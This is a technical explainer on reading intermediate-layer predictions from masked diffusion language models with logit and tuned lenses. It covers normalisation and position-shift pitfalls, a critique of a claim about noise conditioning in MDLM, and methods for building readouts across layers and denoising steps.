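# Logit lens and tuned lens readouts across layers and denoising steps in masked diffusion language models

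## How masked diffusion models write text, and what a lens reads

A masked diffusion language model is a neural network that generates text by filling in blanks. During training, a mask symbol replaces some of the tokens (words or word pieces) in a passage, and the network learns to restore them. To write, the model starts from a row of masks and fills them in over several passes, in no fixed order. Most language models are instead autoregressive, meaning they produce one token at a time from left to right and predict each token from the ones before it.

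Each layer of a language model produces an intermediate vector at every position in the text. A lens converts that vector into a probability distribution over the vocabulary, which amounts to an early guess at a token. Researchers developed lenses for autoregressive models, where each position goes through the layers once. A masked diffusion language model runs the whole text through its layers on every pass, so a lens produces a new series of early guesses at each position every time.

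### Training on randomly masked text

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained LLaDA, a masked diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. For each training passage, they drew a number t uniformly between 0 and 1 and masked each token independently with probability t. Older masked language models such as BERT used a fixed rate. LLaDA has to be trained at all masking levels because generation starts with every response token masked and ends with none masked.

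The training loss is

$$\mathrm{Loss}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i \in M_t} -\log p_\theta(x_0^i \mid x_t)\right]$$

Here x₀ is the original passage of L tokens, x_t is its masked version, M_t is the set of masked positions, and p_θ is the network's predicted distribution. 𝔼 is the average over passages, values of t and random maskings. The term inside the sum is the ordinary cross-entropy penalty, which is large when the network gives the true token a low probability. The sum includes only masked positions.

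The factor 1/t gives each noise level about the same total weight. In a passage of 100 tokens, t = 0.1 masks about ten tokens and gives each a weight of 10, while t = 0.9 masks about ninety and gives each a weight of 1.1, so the weights add up to about 100 in both cases. With this weighting, the loss is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the text, which makes LLaDA a proper generative model rather than one that only fills in masked tokens.

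Each token is masked independently with probability t, so the mask ratio (the share of positions that are masked) varies around t. For evaluation, Nie and colleagues use an equivalent form that masks exactly l of the L tokens and weights the sum by L/l, the inverse of the mask ratio. This form gives stable estimates from 128 random maskings, while independent masking needs more than 1,000. For the same reason, it helps to fix the number of masks when comparing measurements at a given mask ratio.

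### Writing by committing tokens

Generation starts from the prompt followed by a chosen number of masks. Each denoising step runs the full network once over this partly masked sequence and produces a distribution over tokens for every masked position. The sampler takes the top token at each masked position and commits some of these tokens, which replace their masks and become input for later steps. It discards the other predictions and leaves those positions masked. The number of steps is adjustable, and using fewer saves time but lowers quality somewhat.

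In theory the choice of which tokens to commit should be random. To move from masking level t to a lower level s, the sampler puts a fraction s/t of the new predictions back under the mask, which reverses the training process faithfully. Nie and colleagues also give a deterministic rule, low-confidence remasking, under which the sampler commits the predictions with the highest probability. "Remasking" is a slightly misleading word for this. Tokens from earlier steps stay in place, because the algorithm assigns them a confidence of 1, and only fresh predictions go back under the mask. (Implementers should follow the paper's prose here. Its printed pseudocode takes the number of tokens that should remain unmasked and remasks that many.)

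The sampler for the instruction-tuned version of LLaDA also splits the response into blocks and completes them from left to right, applying the confidence rule within each block. The model's training data included short answers padded with end-of-text tokens, so the confidence rule alone would put too many of these tokens in the output.

Suppose the prompt is "What did the cat drink?" and the model writes a five-token response in three steps. An even schedule lowers t from 1 to 2/3, then 1/3, then 0. The number of committed tokens, rounded down, is one after the first step, three after the second and five after the third. The predictions and probabilities in the table are invented, and □ stands for a mask.

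| Step | Input | Mask ratio | Top token at each masked position | Committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | □ □ □ □ □ | 1.0 | The (0.90), cat (0.85), drank (0.60), the (0.30), milk (0.55) | The |
| 2 | The □ □ □ □ | 0.8 | cat (0.93), drank (0.70), some (0.35), milk (0.75) | cat, milk |
| 3 | The cat □ □ milk | 0.4 | drank (0.95), warm (0.50) | drank, warm |

The top token at the fourth position changes at every step, from "the" to "some" and then to "warm" once "milk" has been filled in to its right. The sampler discarded the first two, so neither became input to a later step. Explaining how the model arrived at "warm" requires looking at what the network computed at that position while it was still masked.

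Step 3 also commits two tokens at once. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026), a paper on constrained generation, explains that the model predicts each masked position independently of the others, given the current input. The prediction of "warm" therefore does not depend on which verb the sampler picks in the same step. When a step commits many tokens, neighbouring tokens can each fit the context but not fit each other.

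### Hidden states and the two lenses

Within one denoising step, the network first turns the input at each position, whether a token or the mask symbol, into a vector. Each layer then computes an update and adds it to what is already there:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

The vector h_ℓ is a position's hidden state at layer ℓ, and F_ℓ is that layer's update. Layers also move information between positions. In an autoregressive model, information moves only from left to right, but in LLaDA every position can draw on the whole sequence, so "milk" can influence the blank before it.

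After the last layer, the output head normalises the final hidden state and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U to produce one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

The logit lens applies this same output head to the hidden state of an earlier layer:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\,W_U$$

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, according to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023). Applied to GPT-2, an autoregressive model, it gave distributions that moved fairly steadily towards the final answer from layer to layer. The model's real output is the output head applied to the sum of h_ℓ and all the later layers' updates. The logit lens gives the prediction that would result if those updates were zero.

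That assumption can fail. Later layers may add updates whose average is far from zero, so that an early hidden state is unlike the inputs the output head normally receives. Layers may also represent the same feature along different directions. Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens produced no interpretable predictions before layer 21 in one example from GPT-Neo-2.7B. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. They also measured the lens's bias by comparing its average output distribution with that of the final layer. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the gap was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. On the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by only 0.0068 bits, so the lens itself produced a large part of what it displayed.

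The tuned lens inserts a correction before the output head:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The matrix A_ℓ and the vector b_ℓ form the translator for layer ℓ, an affine map that Belrose and colleagues train to match the model's final output. The vector approximates the average contribution of the skipped layers, and the matrix realigns the hidden state's directions with those of the final layer. The translator reuses the model's output head unchanged, so training only has to fit the vector and a square matrix of the hidden state's width, not a new mapping to the vocabulary. In their autoregressive test models, the tuned lens's predictions had much lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) and much lower bias than the logit lens's.

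Both lenses assume that the model normalises the input to each layer but not the running sum of updates. LLaDA meets this condition because its design is close to that of the autoregressive LLaMA models, so both formulas apply to it unchanged. The lenses' success in GPT-2 does not show that the resulting distributions are informative in LLaDA.

### The models

LLaDA-8B has 32 layers, hidden states of width 4,096, and a vocabulary of 126,464 entries. Nie and colleagues trained it from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens, and it was never an autoregressive model.

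Dream-7B, by contrast, began as an autoregressive model. In *Dream 7B*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) started from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B and continued training on 580 billion tokens, with a loss that again counts only masked positions. Dream keeps Qwen's 28 layers and width of 3,584, as well as the logit shift, the next-token convention in which the hidden state at one position predicts the token at the next. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) describes the two models as sharing the same masking process, which makes them a natural pair for comparison. But they also differ in training data and depth, so a difference between their layers does not by itself show an effect of autoregressive pretraining.

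Two older and much smaller models also appear in lens experiments. Both have versions about the size of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. The first is MDLM, a specific model despite its generic name, introduced by Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues (2024) in *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models*. Its loss is likewise a weighted cross-entropy over masked positions. MDLM also hard-codes its output to give the mask symbol zero probability and to copy visible tokens through unchanged. Anyone reporting lens results on MDLM should therefore state whether the lens includes these substitutions, since the copying happens after the network has run.

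The second is SEDD, from Lou, Meng and Ermon (2023), in *Discrete Diffusion Modeling by Estimating the Ratios of the Data Distribution*. It comes in two variants, and only the "absorb" variant uses masks. The "uniform" variant corrupts text with random tokens, so it has no masked positions to read. SEDD also has a different kind of output. For each position and each candidate token v, the network estimates how probable the sequence would be with v in that place, relative to the sequence as it stands. At a masked position, a short calculation from the masking process gives

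$$\frac{p_t(\text{sequence with } v \text{ at position } i)}{p_t(\text{sequence with the mask at } i)} = \frac{1-t}{t}\; p(v \mid \text{visible tokens})$$

where t is again the masking probability. The second factor is the distribution that LLaDA learns to predict. Dividing SEDD's ratios by their sum over the vocabulary removes the first factor, so a lens on SEDD can still deliver a distribution at masked positions.

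The same equation explains why some of these models take the noise level as an extra input, which is called noise conditioning. SEDD's network receives t because the ratio it predicts depends on t. The distribution over tokens given the visible text does not depend on t, and Nie and colleagues use this result to justify leaving t out of LLaDA's input. *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (2024) takes its title from the same property. Dream's predictor also depends only on the masked sequence. Sahoo and colleagues trained MDLM with and without noise conditioning on a corpus of web text and got similar perplexities, so whether an MDLM model uses the noise level depends on the checkpoint.

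| Model | Starting point | Size | Noise level as input |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | From scratch | 32 layers, width 4,096 | No |
| Dream-7B | Qwen2.5-7B weights | 28 layers, width 3,584 | No |
| MDLM | From scratch | Scale of GPT-2 small | Depends on the checkpoint |
| SEDD | From scratch | Scale of GPT-2 small | Yes |

Without noise conditioning, a model's hidden states depend only on the token sequence. A random sampler with many steps sometimes commits no tokens in a step, and the next pass is then identical to the previous one. Sahoo and colleagues reuse the stored output in these cases instead of running the network again. In SEDD, the hidden states can change even when the text has not, so a difference between lens readouts at two steps may come from the noise input alone.

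### Layer, step, position and status

A readout is the distribution a lens gives for one hidden state. In an autoregressive model, a layer and a position are enough to identify a readout. In a masked diffusion language model, the denoising step must also be specified, because every step recomputes the hidden states at all positions. Steps are numbered upwards from 1 as the text fills in, whereas t in the LLaDA equations runs down from 1 to 0.

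Each readout also has a status, masked or unmasked, depending on whether the network received a mask token at that position in that step. Prompt positions are always unmasked. Under the standard samplers, a response position changes status only once, from masked to unmasked, which *Twist, Don't Tilt* calls monotone unmasking. The record of a generation therefore contains the status of every readout. Labeling the status separately is still worthwhile because the loss covers only masked positions, so it doesn't directly train the output at unmasked ones.

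In the cat example, a 32-layer model gives 32 layers × 3 steps × 5 positions = 480 readouts for the response, compared with 160 for a single pass over the same positions. Of these, 352 come from masked positions and 128 from unmasked ones. The first position is masked in step 1 and unmasked in steps 2 and 3, while the fourth, where "warm" ends up, is masked in all three.

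## Decoding the layers of a single denoising step

Decoding the layers of a single denoising step is almost the same as decoding those of an autoregressive model. Models differ in their output heads and in which position each hidden state predicts, and a mistake about either can produce incorrect readouts that look like real findings.

### The procedure

The input is a partly masked sequence. For the first denoising step, it is the prompt followed by the chosen number of mask tokens. For a later step, it is the sequence at the start of that step. The input can also be made by masking a fixed number of random tokens in a finished text, which sets the mask ratio exactly.

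The network runs once over this sequence, and the program saves the hidden state at every position after every layer. Each layer produces several vectors, so it is easy to save the wrong one. *LogitLens4LLMs* (Wang, 2025) describes a toolkit for Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5, whose designs are close to those of LLaDA and Dream. The toolkit captures four vectors per layer: one after attention, the intermediate running sum, the output of the feed-forward part, and the output of the whole layer. The lens formula uses the last of these. It is also useful to save the embedding that enters the first layer as row 0, which gives a 32-layer model 33 rows.

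Each saved vector then goes through the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix, which produce a score for every vocabulary entry. In LLaDA, the scores at a position are a prediction for that same position. In Dream, they are a prediction for the next position, so the program has to move them one place to the right before comparing them with the text. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities p_v, and two statistics usually summarise the result. One is the top token. The other is the entropy, which measures how spread out the distribution is:

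$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

The entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. For LLaDA's vocabulary of 126,464 entries, the maximum is 11.7 nats (about 16.9 bits), reached when all entries are equally likely.

```
x = prompt tokens followed by n mask symbols
native_logits, states = model(x)   # embedding, then one state per layer

for layer, h in enumerate(states):
    if h is not yet normalised:
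        h = final_norm(h)
    logits = unembed(h)
    if this is the last layer:
        check that logits match native_logits
    if the model uses the logit shift:
        move logits one position to the right
    p = softmax(logits)
    save argmax(p) and entropy(p) for every position
```

The basic check on any lens is to compare its output after the last layer with `native_logits`. No later updates are skipped at that point, so the lens and the model perform the same computation, and their scores must agree at every position up to rounding error. Comparing all the scores is better than comparing only the top tokens, because some errors leave most top tokens unchanged. The check adds almost no computation, since the same pass produces the native logits. Passing it shows that the program applies the head correctly, but not that the readouts from earlier layers are meaningful.

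Row 0 can be used for another check. LLaDA adds position information inside attention, so every mask token enters the first layer as the same vector. The row 0 readouts must therefore be identical at all masked positions, whatever the prompt. If they differ, the program has saved a state from later in the network.

The loop handles one layer at a time to save memory. A hidden state in LLaDA-8B has 4,096 numbers, and the scores computed from it have about 31 times as many. It takes less memory to keep the hidden states and discard each layer's scores once the top tokens and entropies are saved.

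### A famous sentence in LLaDA

An informal run on LLaDA-8B-Base shows what the readouts look like. The input is the five tokens of "The quick brown fox jumps" followed by eight masks.

| Readout | Top tokens at the prompt positions | Top tokens at the masked positions |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 5 | paralleled, awaited, funnels, gfx, tesy | awaited, awaited, then blockList six times |
| Final output | _, quick, brown, fox, jumps | over, the, lazy, dog, ., _, _, jumps |

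After one pass, the model's final output completes the sentence. The three tokens after the full stop are poor, but a sampler that commits only the most confident predictions could replace them at later steps. The model outputs "_" in place of "The" at the first position, but this does not affect generation because the sampler ignores predictions at unmasked positions.

The tokens at layer 5 have nothing to do with the sentence. All eight masks start as the same vector, and five layers may have done little to separate them, which would explain why the output head gives most of them the same top token, "blockList". Which token it repeats probably depends more on the output head than on the text.

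Coherent, low-entropy predictions appear only from about layer 25 of 32. One possible reason is that this is the first denoising step, and the model may do part of the computation in later steps. Another is that predicting eight tokens at once may be harder than predicting one, and so take more layers.

In a variant of the run with a single mask, the final token still appears only in the last layers. This weakens both guesses, because the model receives a sequence with one mask left at the end of a generation and has to make only one prediction. It does not rule them out, since it is one more example and not a controlled experiment. The difficulty of the text is also an unlikely explanation, because this sentence almost certainly appeared many times in the training data.

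The lens itself may also be why readouts become interpretable only in the later layers. The same pattern appeared in Belrose and colleagues' example from GPT-Neo, an autoregressive model. Late readouts are therefore not unique to diffusion models, and they do not show that the computation happens late. *Reliable Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also decodes hidden states from single passes of LLaDA and Dream, but it analyzes only the second half of the layers.

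### "Guinea" before "pig" in Dream

A similar run on Dream uses a sentence about a guinea pig. Dream's early-layer readouts have lower entropy than LLaDA's, but the correct tokens again appear only near the final layer. A plot of entropy alone would therefore misleadingly suggest that Dream settles on its answers much earlier than LLaDA.

The run also produces the readout "Guinea" to the left of the word "pig". Dream attends to the whole sequence, so a hidden state at that position can depend on "pig", which is impossible in an autoregressive model. The readout suggests that Dream used "pig" to predict "Guinea".

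A single readout is weak evidence that the prediction of "Guinea" depends on the word to its right. The words to the left might be enough to suggest it. Also, because of the logit shift, a program that misaligns Dream's readouts will show words one position too early. A direct test would run the model with "pig" visible in the input, then run it again with another noun in its place and everything else unchanged. If the probability of "Guinea" falls sharply, the readout depended on the word to its right.

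### Errors in normalisation

LLaDA and Dream both end with a normalisation called RMSNorm. It divides a hidden state of width d by its root-mean-square size, then multiplies each dimension j by a learned gain g_j:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)_j = g_j\,\frac{h_j}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_k h_k^2}}$$

The division scales all the scores by the same positive factor, so it changes how sharp the distribution is but not which token ranks first. The gain can change the top token because it weights some dimensions more than others.

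A toy model with two dimensions and three tokens illustrates this. The hidden state is (3, 1) and the gain is (0.5, 2). The unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for "over", (0, 1) for "the" and (0.6, 0.6) for "dog".

| Treatment | Vector after treatment | over | the | dog | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | (3, 1) | 3.00 | 1.00 | 2.40 | over |
| Normalised once (correct) | (0.67, 0.89) | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.94 | dog |
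| Normalised twice | (0.42, 2.26) | 0.42 | 2.26 | 1.61 | the |

Without the gain, "over" ranks first because the first dimension is large. Normalising twice applies the gain twice, which overweights the second dimension, so "the" ranks first. If the gain were the same in both dimensions, the second normalisation would change nothing. How much the error distorts the readout in a real model therefore depends on how uneven the model's gains are.

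Double normalisation usually comes from a software convention. Models in Hugging Face's transformers library generally return a list of hidden states in which only the last entry has already gone through the final normalisation. A loop that normalises every entry before decoding it therefore gets every row right except the last, which is normalised twice. On a heat map, the predictions change abruptly in the top row, which looks like a real change in the last layer. Comparing that row with the native logits reveals the error.

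Some implementations apply the final normalisation to the last hidden state before storing it, but the released code for MDLM, *modeling mdlm*, stores every hidden state without it. A program that skips the normalisation for the last entry would therefore decode that entry incorrectly. For any model, comparing the decoded last entry with the native logits shows whether the normalisation still needs to be applied.

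Leaving out the normalisation altogether affects every row and distorts both the entropy and the top tokens. In the toy model, the entropy is 0.88 nats without normalisation and 1.09 with it, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three tokens. Hidden states in networks of this kind usually grow longer with depth. Without normalisation, longer vectors give more extreme scores, so the entropy can fall from layer to layer even if the hidden state's direction never changes. On a plot, this fall would look like growing confidence, though it would mostly be due to the increase in vector length.

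A related mistake is to decode with the input embedding matrix instead of the unembedding matrix. This makes no difference in some language models, which use the same matrix for both. Sahoo and colleagues kept the two separate in MDLM, so decoding with the input matrix there gives meaningless scores.

### Errors in alignment

Wang's formula defines the readout at position t as a distribution over the token at position t + 1, which is correct for the autoregressive models the toolkit supports. Code based on that formula has to drop this one-position shift for LLaDA and keep it for Dream. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) apply lenses to MDLM, SEDD, Dream and LLaDA in *Steering Without Breaking*, a study of how to steer such models. Their table of settings lists the shift only for Dream.

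If Dream completed the fox sentence correctly, a program that ignored the shift would show "over" at the position of "jumps", "the" at the first mask and "lazy" at the second, each one column to the left of the blank it fills. Agreement with the text would be very low even at the last layer, and the readouts at prompt positions would look like predictions of the following word.

The basic check can miss this error. If the model returns unshifted logits and the sampler shifts them, the lens and the native logits are misaligned in the same way and match perfectly. Catching the error therefore requires comparing the aligned last-layer readouts with the distributions that the sampler uses at the masked positions.

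The shift also means that Dream's prediction for a masked position may come from the hidden state at an unmasked one. For example, the prediction for the first mask after the prompt comes from the hidden state at the last prompt token. An analysis of Dream should therefore record whether the predicted position is masked and whether the position that supplied the hidden state is masked. The first position in the sequence has no left neighbour and so no aligned readout, but this rarely matters because that position is normally part of the prompt.

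### Output heads that include the noise level

In MDLM and SEDD, the output head contains a normalisation, an unembedding matrix, and a scale and shift that can depend on the noise level. Zhou and colleagues tested how much the scale and shift matter by comparing two lenses on 200 generated samples from each model. The bare lens multiplies the hidden state by the unembedding matrix and, according to their formula, does not normalise it first. The conditioned lens applies the full output head. They measured each lens's agreement with the finished text, which is the share of positions where its top token is the one the model eventually wrote.

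| Model | Highest agreement, bare lens | Highest agreement, full head |
|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 8% | 87% |
| SEDD | 72% | 86% |

Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap in MDLM to the noise level. In their view, the hidden states are "essentially unreadable" without it. The gap is certainly large, but the two lenses differ in several other ways. According to the released code, MDLM's full head computes

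$$z = W\left[(1 + s(c)) \odot g \odot \mathrm{LN}(h) + b(c)\right] + a$$

LN normalises the hidden state by subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation, and g is again a gain. The network computes the scale s and the shift b from the vector c, which encodes the noise level. The vector a gives each vocabulary entry a fixed bonus or penalty. The symbol ⊙ means entrywise multiplication.

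The bare lens keeps only W and h, leaving out the mean subtraction, the rescaling, the gain, the scale, the shift and the fixed bonuses. Of these, only the scale and the shift can carry information about noise, but omitting any of them could change the top token. If b is constant, for example, it adds the same amount to a given token's score at every position, so without it some tokens would score too high relative to others throughout the text.

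#### Whether MDLM receives the noise level

MDLM models text well without being given the noise level. Sahoo and colleagues trained one version with the noise level and one without it, which reached perplexities of 23.21 and 23.05, respectively.

When the `time_conditioning` setting in the released code is off, the network replaces the noise level with zero before it computes c. The setting is off in kuleshov-group's *mdlm-owt / config.json*, the configuration file for the public checkpoint trained on OpenWebText, and in a second checkpoint that kuleshov-group published to run without a specialised attention library. Both checkpoints receive information about the noise level only from the masks in the text.

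The scale and the shift do not vanish in these checkpoints. The layer that produces them has learned parameters of its own, so they become fixed vectors, the same for every text, step and position. The head then simplifies to

$$z = W'\,\mathrm{LN}(h) + a'$$

where W′ is the unembedding matrix with the gain and the scale folded in, and a′ combines the fixed bonuses with the effect of the shift. This is an ordinary logit lens with one extra constant per token.

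The MDLM that Zhou and colleagues studied has the same depth, width and training corpus as the public checkpoints. If it is one of them, the noise level cannot explain any of the gap between 8% and 87%, which would have to come from the missing normalisation and constants. If it was trained with noise conditioning, the noise level may also contribute, but the comparison does not separate its effect from the others.

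#### Further evidence from the same study

The SEDD result also fits poorly with the noise explanation. SEDD's network does depend on the noise level, so if hidden states were unreadable without the noise level, the bare lens should fail badly on SEDD, but it reaches 72%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that SEDD's different training loss makes its hidden states easier to read.

A simpler reason may be that the factor (1 − t)/t in SEDD's ideal ratios is the same for every token, so a lens can find the top token without it. But this argument applies to the ideal output, and intermediate layers may use the noise level differently.

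Another part of the study suggests that MDLM's hidden states are not so opaque. Zhou and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a hidden state as a small number of active features. They then multiplied feature directions by the unembedding matrix, without normalisation or a noise level. One feature that is more active in sports news than in business news gave "midfield", "winger" and "Championship" among its top tokens. Other features gave word fragments, and all of them had been selected for telling topics apart, so they are not a fair sample. Still, the result shows that the unembedding matrix alone can decode some directions in MDLM into meaningful tokens.

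Unlike a whole hidden state, a feature direction leaves out whatever all hidden states have in common, such as a large constant offset. If such an offset dominates the bare lens's output, subtracting the mean and adding the right constants could restore the readouts without using the noise level. Nobody has yet tested this explanation.

The autoencoders also did not take the noise level as an input. Zhou and colleagues divided their MDLM data into five noise bands and measured how well each of the most informative features separated two classes of text in each band. For 65% to 90% of these features, depending on the layer and the attribute, the separation had a coefficient of variation below 25% across the bands. Information about topic and sentiment is therefore fairly stable across noise levels, although information about exact tokens might not be.

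In the larger models, the bare lens's agreement peaks at 93% on Dream and 100% on LLaDA, even though the formula omits their final normalisation too. Perhaps the gains in those models seldom change the top token, or perhaps the experiment's code applied a normalisation that the formula leaves out. A replication should report exactly what the bare lens includes.

#### A control that would separate the causes

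We can find the cause by adding the parts of the head one at a time while keeping the saved hidden states fixed. The list below outlines a proposed experiment for an MDLM checkpoint trained with noise conditioning.

| Version of the head | What it adds |
|---|---|
| 1. Unembedding only | Nothing (the bare lens) |
| 2. Normalisation without gain | Mean subtraction and rescaling |
| 3. Normalisation with gain | Learned weights for the dimensions |
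| 4. Full head, one noise level for all steps | Scale, shift and fixed bonuses |
| 5. Full head, correct noise level | Information about the current step |
| 6. Full head, noise levels shuffled between steps | Wrong information about the current step |

Any improvement from version 1 to version 3 has nothing to do with the noise level. Version 4 includes a scale and a shift that do not depend on the step. If versions 4 and 6 both stay near 87%, the head does not need the correct noise level. If both fall towards 8% and only version 5 does well, Zhou and colleagues are right.

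The same experiment works on SEDD, whose network always receives the noise level. Again, the hidden states must come from passes with the correct noise level, and only the noise level given to the head should change. Otherwise the computation in the earlier layers would change too, and a fall in agreement could come from either those layers or the head.

On the public MDLM checkpoints, versions 1 to 4 can show only how much of the gap the normalisation and the constants explain by themselves, because with `time_conditioning` off, the model's native head is the head at noise level zero. The lens must not pass the true noise level to the head. The code sets the noise level to zero at the start of the network's forward pass, but a lens that calls the output head directly bypasses that line. Given the true noise level, the head would apply a scale and a shift that the model never used in training.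 Comparing the last layer's readout with the native logits would catch this error. In this code, the native logits are the head's raw scores, before the sampler rules out the mask symbol and copies the visible tokens.

This experiment should measure agreement with the top token of the native output at the same step, rather than with the finished text. At the last layer, the full head produces the model's own output, so the 87% in Zhou and colleagues' comparison is how often that output matches the finished text. Part of the remaining 13% comes from the choice of reference, since MDLM samples its tokens and does not always pick the most probable one. Against the native output, the full head scores 100% at the last layer by definition, and any shortfall in the other versions comes from the parts they leave out or get wrong.

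## Recording every layer at every denoising step

Running the lens at every denoising step of a generation gives a readout for each layer, step and position. A readout surface is a table or heat map that summarizes these readouts, with layers on one axis and steps on the other. Each cell is an average over positions, and usually over many generated texts. How the surface looks depends on which positions are averaged, which token is used as the reference and what the horizontal axis measures.

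### Building the surface

The program runs an ordinary generation and decodes every layer at each step. For a 128-token response that LLaDA-8B writes in 64 steps, the embedding and the 32 layers give 33 × 64 × 128 = 270,336 readouts. At two bytes per number, the hidden states take about 2.2 GB and the scores over the full vocabulary about 68 GB, so discarding the scores matters even more than for a single pass.

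Some statistics can't be computed during the run because they depend on information from later steps. One example is the probability that layer 20 assigns at step 3 to a token that the sampler writes at step 50. To compute it, the program can save the partly masked sequence at the start of each step and rerun the network on the saved sequences once the text is complete. LLaDA's hidden states depend only on the sequence, so the rerun reproduces them up to rounding. For a model with noise conditioning, the program also needs to save the noise level of each step.

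### The reference token

| Reference token | Question it answers | Agreement at the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Top token of the same step's final output | How deep in this pass does the prediction become readable? | 100% by definition |
| Token in the finished text | How early, in layers and steps, is the eventual token readable? | Below 100% wherever the prediction later changes |
| Known correct token | When does the right answer become readable? | The model's accuracy at that step |

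In the cat example, the top token at the fourth position is "the" at step 1, but the finished text has "warm" there. If layer 30 also gives "the" at step 1, its readout matches that step's output but differs from the finished text. The difference arises because the input changed after step 1 and changed the prediction, not because the lens failed.

The finished text also depends on the sampler. In *Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2026) replaced the learned network with exact probabilities from a known Markov chain, in which each token depends only on the one before it. Samplers that used few steps still produced pairs of neighbouring tokens at the wrong frequencies. A surface measured against the finished text can therefore change with the number of steps even when the network stays the same.

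The finished text can also be wrong. In *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to LLaDA-8B-Instruct on ten grade-school maths problems from GSM8K, using the finished text as a "pseudo clean target". The unmodified model solved seven of the ten, so some of the reference texts probably contained errors.

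Using a known correct token as the reference avoids this problem, but such a token is harder to get. In free generation, the correct number can appear at a different position in each run. Masking tokens in human-written text and using the originals as the reference is easier.

When readouts are compared with the finished text, last-layer agreement at the final step can be perfect by construction. Zhong and colleagues sampled at temperature 0, where the sampler always takes the top token. When it commits a position, the last-layer readout at that step must therefore match the finished text. The final step commits every remaining mask, so 100% agreement there would not be evidence about the model.

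### What to put in the cells

Let G be the group of positions in the average, rᵢ the reference token at position i, and p the readout at layer ℓ and step s. Agreement is then

$$\mathrm{Agreement}_{\ell,s} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i \in G} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max_v\, p_{\ell,s,i}(v) = r_i\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Entropy, averaged over the same group, needs no reference token.

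LLaDA's vocabulary includes the mask symbol, so a lens can return it as the top token. Zhong and colleagues suppress its score before they compute accuracy. Without this correction, agreement can be lower in any layer where the mask symbol often ranks first.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to the final layer compares whole distributions:

$$D_{\ell,s,i} = \sum_v p_{L,s,i}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{L,s,i}(v)}{p_{\ell,s,i}(v)}$$

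Here L is the last layer. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same, and large when the earlier layer gives little probability to tokens that are likely in the final output. Suppose the final output gives "warm" 0.6, "cold" 0.3 and "fresh" 0.1. One earlier layer gives 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, and another gives 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. Both rank "warm" first. The second has lower entropy but a larger divergence, 0.36 nats against 0.11, so low entropy does not show that a layer is close to the final output.

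The settling layer is the first layer after which the top token stays fixed:

$$\ell^*_{s,i} = \min\left\{\ell : \arg\max_v\, p_{k,s,i}(v) = \arg\max_v\, p_{L,s,i}(v)\ \text{ for all } k \ge \ell\right\}$$

If the readouts at layers 28 to 32 are "milk", "warm", "cold", "warm", "warm", the final token first appears at layer 29 but settles at layer 31. Zhong and colleagues counted how often predictions changed from wrong to correct, and from correct to wrong, between adjacent layers. In the later layers, corrections outnumber reversals, but both occur, so using a token's first appearance to estimate when it settles can give too early a layer.

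The same idea applies across denoising steps. *CAI-DLLM* (2026), a paper on faster inference, counts a token as stable once its top prediction has stayed the same for three consecutive steps. This rule is weaker than the definition of the settling layer, because a prediction can hold for three steps and then change. It is also informative only while the position is masked, because the input token stays the same after the commit.

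### Steps or mask ratio

In MDLM, the choice of horizontal axis makes little difference. *Not All Denoising Steps Are Equal* (Sedykh, Sorokin and Malykh, 2026) describes a linear schedule in which about half the positions are still masked halfway through the steps.

LLaDA's block-wise sampler breaks this link. Zhong and colleagues generated 128 tokens in 64 steps, in four blocks of 32. An even schedule then commits two tokens per step and finishes a block every 16 steps. Their pooled average covers the response only up to the end of the current block, which gives the following mask ratios at the start of each step:

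| Step | Whole response | Up to the end of the current block | Current block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16 | 77% | 6% | 6% |
| 17 | 75% | 50% | 100% |
| 32 | 52% | 3% | 6% |
| 33 | 50% | 33% | 100% |
| 64 | 2% | 2% | 6% |

Between steps 16 and 17, the share of masked positions in the average jumps from 6% to 50%. Any statistic that differs between masked and unmasked positions will jump too, even though the sampler has added only two tokens.

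Mask ratio is usually the better axis for questions about the network. A model without noise conditioning gives the same readouts for the same sequence, whether it occurs at step 5 of one run or step 50 of another. Mask ratio also allows comparison between a 64-step run and a 256-step run. Step number suits questions about the sampler, such as how many passes one could skip by stopping early.

Both are necessary when a sampler can remask tokens. In ReMDM, one of the samplers that Tang and colleagues compare, a committed token can be masked again. The number of masks therefore may not fall at every step, and a position can switch between masked and unmasked several times.

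### What passes from one step to the next

Within a denoising step, each layer receives the hidden states of the layer before it, so readouts across layers follow a chain of computation. Readouts across steps don't follow such a chain because a standard sampler keeps only the tokens when a step ends, as Zhong and colleagues point out, and the next step starts from the embeddings.

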